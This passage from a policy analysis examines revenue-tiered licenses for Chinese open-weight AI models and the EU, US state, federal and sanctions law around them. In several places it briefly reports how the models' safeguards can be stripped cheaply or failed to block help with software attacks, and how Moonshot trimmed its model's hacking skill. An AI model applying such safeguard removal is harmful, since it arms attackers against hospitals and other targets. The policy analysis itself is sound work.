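Whether a developer gets the exemption depends largely on its license. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A license does not qualify if, for example, it bans commercial use, requires a further license above a certain number of users, or is free for small companies but charges large ones. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

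The Commission does not appear to have ruled on any of the licenses below, so the last column is a reading of its guidelines.

| Model | Relevant term | Does the license qualify for the exemption? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the name | Probably: developers may require credit |
| Kimi K3 | Large hosts need a separate agreement | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Large hosts and work assistants need a separate license | No |
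| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users must send an email or get authorization | No |
| GLM-5.3 | The largest hosts must pass a security review | Probably not |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard MIT license | Yes |

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case because the guidelines allow some safety terms. A developer may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restriction is proportionate and uses objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. Z.ai could argue that its review meets this test. But the review depends on a host's revenue, not on what the host's customers do with the model, and Z.ai has published no standard for passing. A ban on anyone using GLM-5.3 to attack computer networks would be much more likely to meet the test. The guidelines therefore favor bans that apply to all users over duties that apply only to large ones.

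Losing the exemption adds to the developer's duties but not to the large licensee's. Some of the added duties could still improve safety. For example, Moonshot would have to tell a bank that builds on Kimi K3 about the model's limits, which the K3 license does not require. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply.

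The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source developers does not cover the most powerful models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 calculations. Whatever license they use, developers of such models must also test them, reduce their most serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 30% of the AI Act's limit. Kimi K3 has almost three times as many total parameters and could well exceed the limit. In that case, Moonshot gave up nothing under the Act by adding its threshold clause.

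A developer can also exclude the EU from its license, as Tencent does for several of its Hunyuan models. If a company still builds such a model into a product for the EU market, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The exclusion does move the provider's legal duties from the developer to the deployer, but only when the deployer ignores the license.

### When a company modifies the model

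Most companies that adapt a model do not become responsible for it under the AI Act. The Commission considers a company the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

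A bank that fine-tunes MiniMax M3 on a few thousand complaint letters would be far below the limit. Cursor's own training made up about three quarters of the computing behind Composer 2. That training used about three times as much computing as the Kimi base model, or nine times the limit. If a coding model is general enough for the Act to cover, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, though its duties would extend only to its own changes.

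Compute is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's China committee, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. The Commission could still decide that removing the safeguards significantly changed the model's risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. A host that serves unmodified weights does not become the provider.

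### Laws with their own size thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York revised its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

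SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the company that trains a model, while the threshold in Moonshot's license applies to the company that uses it. A cloud company with $40 billion in revenue that runs GLM-5.3 but trains nothing is not a frontier developer under SB 53, however many customers it serves. Amazon and Microsoft train their own models, but that does not make them the developers of GLM-5.3.

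The EU's Digital Services Act is the clearest law with a size threshold for companies that use AI, although it was not written for AI. It covers online platforms and search engines, and its heaviest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies of that size must assess the risks of their services every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. A social network that large that built Kimi K3 into its feed would have to include the model in its assessment. The Commission has enforced the Act, fining X €120 million in December 2025, although for transparency failures rather than an unsafe product. The heaviest duties do not apply to a bank's internal tools or a host that sells model access to businesses.

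| Law | Whom it binds | Size threshold | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers | None for the basic duties | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 calculations; $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
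| New York RAISE Act | Developers | Similar to California's | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly EU users | European Commission | 6% of worldwide revenue |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None | Injured people, in court | No fine: $1,000 per violation or the actual loss |
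| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | None | City consumer agency | $1,500 per violation |

### Laws that already bind deployers

Legislators usually regulate deployers by what they use AI for, as the last two laws in the table show. SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to companies that offer chatbots as companions. These companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. MiniMax M3's license requires no such precautions, but SB 243 applies whichever model the company chose and wherever it got the weights.

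Under Local Law 144, employers that screen candidates with automated tools must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. An older federal law requires American lenders to tell rejected loan applicants the specific reasons, even if a model recommended the rejection. Moonshot's license exempts this kind of internal use.

The EU AI Act goes further on lending and hiring, which it classes as high-risk. A bank that builds its own tool for judging borrowers would have to test it, keep records, arrange human oversight and monitor the results. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but negotiators for the EU's parliament and member states agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027. Other rules for deployers, such as the ban on using AI to exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, have applied since February 2025.

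China regulates hosts and deployers more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must stop illegal content when it finds it, report it to the authorities and handle complaints, even if the company relies on someone else's model. The rules also serve state censorship, so they are an awkward example for other countries to follow.

### Bills before the US Congress

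*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals are aimed at developers and would affect hosts and deployers mostly indirectly.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Approval would matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. The bill would give hosts no duties of their own, but they could not offer an American model that had not been approved for release. The bill would be much harder to apply to a developer that posts its weights from China.

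The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers could respond with licenses that require deployers to install filters and report accidents, and might also require large deployers to share the cost of compensating victims. The draft would be less useful to a hospital if criminals used a model to attack it, because the model would have done what its users intended. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

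Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version put its duties on "large frontier developers" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would have displaced some state laws, including SB 53, but left states free to regulate deployers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again.

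### When the law stands in the way of a deal

Two parties can make a separate agreement only if they may lawfully deal with each other. In August 2026 The Next Web reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested adding Moonshot to US trade blacklists. American officials accused the company of training on the outputs of other companies' models and of acquiring chips illegally, which Moonshot denies. Bessent has also suggested pressuring companies that use Chinese AI, according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. The government does not appear to have blacklisted Moonshot since.

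The effect would depend on the list. Z.ai's parent company, Zhipu, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes such a listing as effectively cutting off US access without a license. But Amazon reportedly shares its revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai, so the listing evidently has not stopped American companies from using the model or paying for it.

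The listing may be a bigger obstacle to the security review. Z.ai might want to see the code of Amazon's filters or unpublished technical documents to find out how Amazon blocks attacks. Sending software or technology to a company on the Entity List generally requires a license from the Commerce Department, which could refuse it. Export law may therefore make it difficult for Amazon to share the information a serious review would need, even if it lets Amazon pay Z.ai.

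Treasury sanctions would be more severe, since they generally forbid Americans to do business with a sanctioned company at all. Interconnected argues that Moonshot has made itself easier to sanction by requiring hosts to sign agreements. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that merely downloading open weights might count as an exempt transfer of information, but a revenue-sharing contract is plainly business. The same distinction between downloading and contracting applies to another Commerce Department power, which lets it block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries.

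If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Amazon would have to end its agreement, including any safety terms in it, and would then have no permission under the public license to offer Kimi K3 commercially. A host with $5 million in revenue needs no agreement, and neither does a bank that uses the model internally, so on Harrell's argument both might lawfully continue. The sanctions would end Moonshot's dealings with the large hosts but leave the weights in circulation. A court might also be reluctant to enforce a license condition that the law forbids anyone to meet.

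China's government could block agreements too. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the country's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. One Chinese scholar has proposed security assessments and export controls for frontier models, and a ban on open release of the most sensitive ones. The proposal has not become law. If it did, Z.ai might need the Chinese government's approval before licensing a new model to an American host.

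### What the House report found

On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor.

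A large deployer may have little contact with the developer. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's machines, including one in an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba therefore has no contract with either company through which it could ask for a filter or an incident report. The lack of a contract isn't evidence that either company broke a license, since many Qwen models require no agreement.

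The chairs see the new licenses as a commercial trap, warning that a model that is cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on. They compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later could take years. The report also recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Any of these measures would lead companies to replace Chinese models rather than run them more safely.

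### Could public law back up a license duty?

Governments can set conditions as customers. An agency that buys AI services could require the host to run a filter, report serious incidents and submit to inspections, whichever model the host offers. A contractor that knowingly lies to the US government about meeting such a requirement risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Act also lets an employee who knows about the lie sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which gives insiders a reason to reveal breaches that outsiders can't see. These conditions would bind only companies that sell to the government, but those include the largest cloud companies, which might find it simpler to use the same safeguards for all their customers.

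Consumer-protection law can let a regulator enforce a company's public promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive their customers. After it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, the company accepted an FTC order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If a cloud company falsely advertised that it had passed Z.ai's security review, the FTC could act without deciding who owns the weights. A license could make use of this by requiring large hosts to publicly describe their safeguards. But this kind of enforcement depends on a host having made a promise, so its lawyers may advise it to make none.

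A legislature could also let injured people sue, which would settle the question at issue in the Vizio case, at least for AI products. California's SB 243 already does so for companion chatbots. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That draft targets developers, but the deployer is often the company that could have prevented the harm.

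The most direct approach is to impose the duty by statute, independent of the license. The SAFE KIDS Act, a separate bill from the SAFE AI Act, would require design guardrails and parental settings for AI chatbots, according to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). A company could not avoid such a duty by downloading the weights from a mirror or switching to an MIT-licensed model.

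In 2025 the Trump administration considered applying this approach to hosts. Axios reports that the proposed order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. The order would have covered the large hosts that Z.ai's review is meant for, and many smaller ones, without Z.ai's cooperation. But nobody can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so cautious hosts might have treated the order as a ban. A duty to run specified tests and fix any failures would be easier to meet and to check.

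A statute also needs enforcement. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish, and found 18. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. The city could close that gap by requiring employers to declare when they use hiring software, so that inspectors would know where to look.

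## Does tying licenses to revenue create accountability or only the look of it?

A company is accountable for safety if someone can find out what it did, demand changes and penalize it for refusing. A revenue threshold picks out the companies most likely to respond to such pressure. But the developer decides whether to apply it, and usually has stronger reasons to press for payment than for safety.

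### The case for accountability

Large companies have lawyers who read licenses, and they have more to lose than small companies from breaking a contract because their reputations took years to build. Klyman expects most companies to obey acceptable-use policies but doubts that the policies change what the average individual does. Henderson and Lemley are skeptical of such terms in general but accept that a company may obey a legally doubtful term to avoid a long and costly lawsuit. If so, a developer can get a company to comply without having a winning case, as long as the company's lawyers would rather avoid the dispute. Cursor's quick admission that it had failed to credit Kimi fits this view.

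A revenue threshold also limits the safety duty to companies that can afford it. A $2 million safety review would ruin a start-up but hardly affect a large cloud company. noze concludes that the GLM-5.3 license works like the MIT license for any company smaller than the cloud giants. Researchers and small firms can therefore keep using the model freely.

Henderson and Lemley think a license term is most likely to hold up in court when the user has entered into an agreement with the developer. A signed agreement can also allow audits, like the token audits that Reuters reported in Moonshot AI's talks with the American cloud companies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that government controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The same reasoning could apply to private contracts,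 and a large host is an obvious chokepoint.

Finally, oversight costs money, because somebody has to test filters, read incident reports and answer hosts' questions, and free downloads don't fund that work. No prominent writer seems to have defended revenue sharing for this reason, but one existing deal suggests how it could work. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the chief executive of DigitalOcean, a mid-sized cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. He said such paid partnerships include technical help and early access to the next model. A developer in that position has staff who know the host's systems, and it can withhold help and early access that the host values.

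### Revenue is a poor measure of danger

A revenue threshold that exempts students also exempts criminals with little or no revenue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks on software. Anyone who can run the weights can get that help, and a person with no revenue never has to contact Moonshot, the model's developer.

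The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model, remove its safety training and train it further for attacks. An attacker who reasons this way would also avoid a well-monitored host.

Small hosts also fall below the revenue limits. Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of AI tokens in China, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025. That is far below the limits in the licenses for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. In China, those limits currently affect only the cloud businesses of much larger groups, such as Alibaba and Baidu.

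A defender of revenue thresholds can reply that nobody designed them to catch criminals. Carelessness does more damage at a company with more customers, so a filter at Amazon protects more people than the same filter at a small host. This is a good reply for harms that users encounter by accident, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but a weaker one for deliberate attacks, because a customer whom Amazon blocks can open an account elsewhere. If the aim is to limit careless harm, the number of people who depend on a product would be a better measure than its owner's total revenue.

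### What the developer stands to lose

Sharing a host's revenue gives the developer a reason not to act against the host. If Moonshot receives up to 30% of what a host earns from Kimi K3, each month of suspension also costs Moonshot its share. The pressure is greater now because Moonshot is preparing for a possible stock market listing in Hong Kong, according to 凤凰网's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026), and investors will want to see sales grow. 钛媒体 reported that Z.ai's parent company has also said revenue sharing with overseas clouds could become a large business.

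Henderson and Lemley expect developers to enforce terms against competitors long before they enforce terms about responsible use. They also see a reason for AI companies to avoid court altogether. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbid copying, so persuading a judge to enforce their own terms would strengthen the websites' case against them.

The developer has some selfish reasons to care about safety. A notorious attack through a large host could lead customers to avoid the model or governments to ban it. MiniMax tightened a license because badly run copies were hurting its reputation. But reputation gives a developer more reason to protect quality than safety, because customers notice poor answers immediately, while a missing filter may go unnoticed for years.

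Z.ai's security review, which noze describes as "a discretionary authorisation", could also serve as a pretext for holding up a competing host. However, the $10 billion threshold exempts most competitors, and Z.ai wants large clouds to distribute its model. Because Z.ai earns money every time Amazon's customers use GLM-5.3, it also has a motive to pass Amazon quickly. As Z.ai gains more from distribution, concern should shift from unfair rejections to easy approvals.

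### Will hosts switch to another model?

The legal caution that makes large companies obey licenses can also make them avoid models with restrictive licenses. Klyman points out that a risk-averse legal team may recommend a model without restrictions instead. Many are available, including V4-Pro, which DeepSeek still publishes under the MIT license. Brand and Lambert warn that uncertain wording, such as GLM-5.3's undefined "affiliates", matters more when users have many good alternatives. Cloud companies responded similarly when database makers restricted their licenses.

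Amazon's behavior is the best evidence against this. It reportedly shares revenue from both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although it could have offered only models that cost it nothing. Customers ask for particular models, and a host that lacks one may lose them. If a host will give up a noticeable share of its sales to offer a model, a filter that costs much less should not deter it. This holds only while the model is clearly better than its free rivals, or at least more popular.

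Downloads of the two GLM-5.3 models are weak evidence of switching. By September 2, 2026, about a week after both appeared, people had downloaded the MIT-licensed Flash version 4.7 times as often as GLM-5.3. But Flash has 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3, so far more people can run it. Flash is also far cheaper to use, and Z.ai had already offered it anonymously as "Ox Alpha", prompting days of speculation about who had made it.

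The license probably explains very little of the gap. Only the very largest hosts need Z.ai's review, and there are too few of them to account for a difference of nearly 350,000 downloads. A large host also needs to download a model only once to serve millions of customers, so we can learn almost nothing from the download count about the companies that have a reason to switch.

An older comparison has the same weakness. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth of those for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. But Kimi K2 Thinking's license required only very large products to display the model's name, which would not have deterred ordinary users. A better test would examine which models the largest hosts decline to offer, and why.

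### When does it pay to comply?

A simple model brings these incentives together. Suppose a license requires a company to run a filter. The company compares the cost of the filter, C, with what it risks by not running one. It risks a penalty, F, and the value of continued supply, V, which is the developer's help and access to its next model. It loses these only if the developer discovers the breach and acts, which has probability p. A company that cares only about money complies when

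C < p × (F + V)

All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Company | C | p | F | V | Expected loss from a breach | Cheapest course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host without an audit | $2 million | 5% | $10 million | $20 million | $1.5 million | Break the duty |
| Host with a yearly audit | $2 million | 30% | $10 million | $20 million | $9 million | Comply |
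| Audited host with a close substitute under the MIT license | $2 million | 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $3.3 million | Switch models |
| Bank running its own copy | $2 million | 1% | $10 million | $0 | $0.1 million | Break the duty |

The audit changes the host's decision without any increase in the penalty. If a close substitute exists, however, the host can also lawfully drop the model. It would then lose only the $1 million that continued supply was worth, which is cheaper than either complying or cheating. An audit can therefore cause a license to lose all its licensees if the free alternatives are good enough. The bank needs nothing further from the developer, and the developer will probably never learn what the bank does. The bank could switch too, but testing a replacement would probably cost more than the $100,000 it risks by staying.

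The developer has its own sum to do. It enforces the duty when its gain, G, exceeds its costs, K:

G > K

Suppose the audited host sells $50 million of the model's output a year and pays the developer 30%, or $15 million. Suspending the host for three months would cost the developer $3.75 million in lost payments. Legal fees add $1 million, so K is $4.75 million. If showing firmness is worth only $1 million to the developer, it will take no action because acting would cost more than that.

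Now suppose the host runs its filter but hides $20 million of its sales. The developer is owed $6 million, and recovering it costs $1 million in accountants' and lawyers' fees, so it will pursue the money. But it ignores a missing filter, even though it has the same audit right. Once the host realizes this, its estimate of p for the filter falls back toward zero, and it stops running it.

Neither sum includes the harm to anyone else. If the missing filter lets criminals do $100 million of damage to hospitals, a $2 million filter is worth having, but the $100 million does not appear in C, p, F, V, G or K. The host and the developer would make the same choices even if the damage were $1 billion.

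The companies take harm into account when one of them has to pay for it. If the host expected to bear just 5% of the hospitals' losses, it would face a $5 million cost and would install the filter whatever the license required. With its video model H3, MiniMax demands precautions from licensees in places where it fears legal trouble itself. Huxiu reports that the model's license excludes the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea. A MiniMax employee attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the company cited changing regulation in the other places. Organizations in the excluded places can still apply for permission, but they must promise to take compliance measures.

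A law can also give the developer a reason to enforce its license. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to bind licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours, so doing nothing carries a legal risk. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much with open weights. They expect that courts will not enforce the term, which would leave licensees with very little incentive to comply.

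### Do terms work without enforcement?

Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it. Klyman adds that most users have no wish to produce forbidden content, so a policy can guide them without policing. On this view, a company's engineers can learn from a license what responsible use looks like, and the cautious ones can cite it in meetings. The filter's real cost to such a company may be lower than C, because some of its staff wanted one anyway.

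Henderson and Lemley draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact. If only honest people obey unenforceable terms, the terms may stop useful work without stopping attackers. Their example is Meta's license for Llama 3.2, which forbade users to intentionally circumvent the model's safety measures and made no exception for research, so anyone testing how easily those measures failed would have had to break the license. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers with acceptable-use policies, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

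Which effect is larger depends on what the term requires of people who obey it. Honest researchers who obey a ban on defeating safeguards have to stop looking for flaws, whereas a duty to run a filter makes honest hosts protect their customers. The warning therefore applies much more strongly to broad bans than to duties that apply only above a revenue threshold. Z.ai's review doesn't deter academics, because no university runs a hosting business with $10 billion in revenue. MiniMax M3's bans are riskier because they apply to everyone, and a researcher who checks whether the model will generate illegal content may have to generate some.

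Henderson and Lemley also warn that people may believe a license protects them when nobody is enforcing it, a risk that applies to every kind of term. In 2024 NTIA asked whether open models could make decisions in areas such as health care and housing less fair. Meta answered in part that Llama 2's policy prohibited certain high-risk uses. A regulator who accepted that answer might have seen less need for a law. Confidential agreements make it harder to judge such claims, because outsiders cannot tell which restrictions apply to a developer's largest customers.

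License terms can even reduce the developer's accountability. Klyman describes acceptable-use policies as a way to move responsibility to users, and points to Meta's Llama licenses, which required users to cover Meta's costs if someone sued over their use of the model. A large deployer is often well placed to prevent harm, so shifting some responsibility to it makes sense. But the developer chose what to train the model on and when to publish it, and no licensee can change those decisions.

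### A measure that binds every user

Moonshot AI changed Kimi K3.1 Pro itself before publishing it. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. As the company increased that training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot AI traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the open-weight version's training but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

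Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the model's failures but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

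Even so, the cuts apply to people whom no license tier can reach, such as a criminal with a private copy, a small host, or a bank that never contacts Moonshot. They also apply to a copy downloaded from a mirror with no license file. Nobody has to agree to them, and Moonshot does not have to discover a breach or sue anyone.

Moonshot gave up some of its product's ability without payment, which the simple model of incentives would not have predicted. The company said it did not want its open release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It may also have wanted to look responsible while American officials were threatening to blacklist it. Either way, Moonshot made the decision alone and did not need a host's cooperation.

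Removing data has drawbacks that a license duty does not. It weakens the model for people who repair software as well as people who attack it. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, so they may gain more from capable models. Moonshot itself notes that open models can help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. A well-run license tier could give vetted defenders the full model, whereas everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same reduced one. A skilled attacker could also restore some of the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on public security material.

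Users can switch away from a trimmed model just as hosts can switch away from a restrictive license. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. The untrimmed version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the version Moonshot released scored 4.7 points below V4.1-Flash, so an attacker who wants the stronger model can download DeepSeek's.
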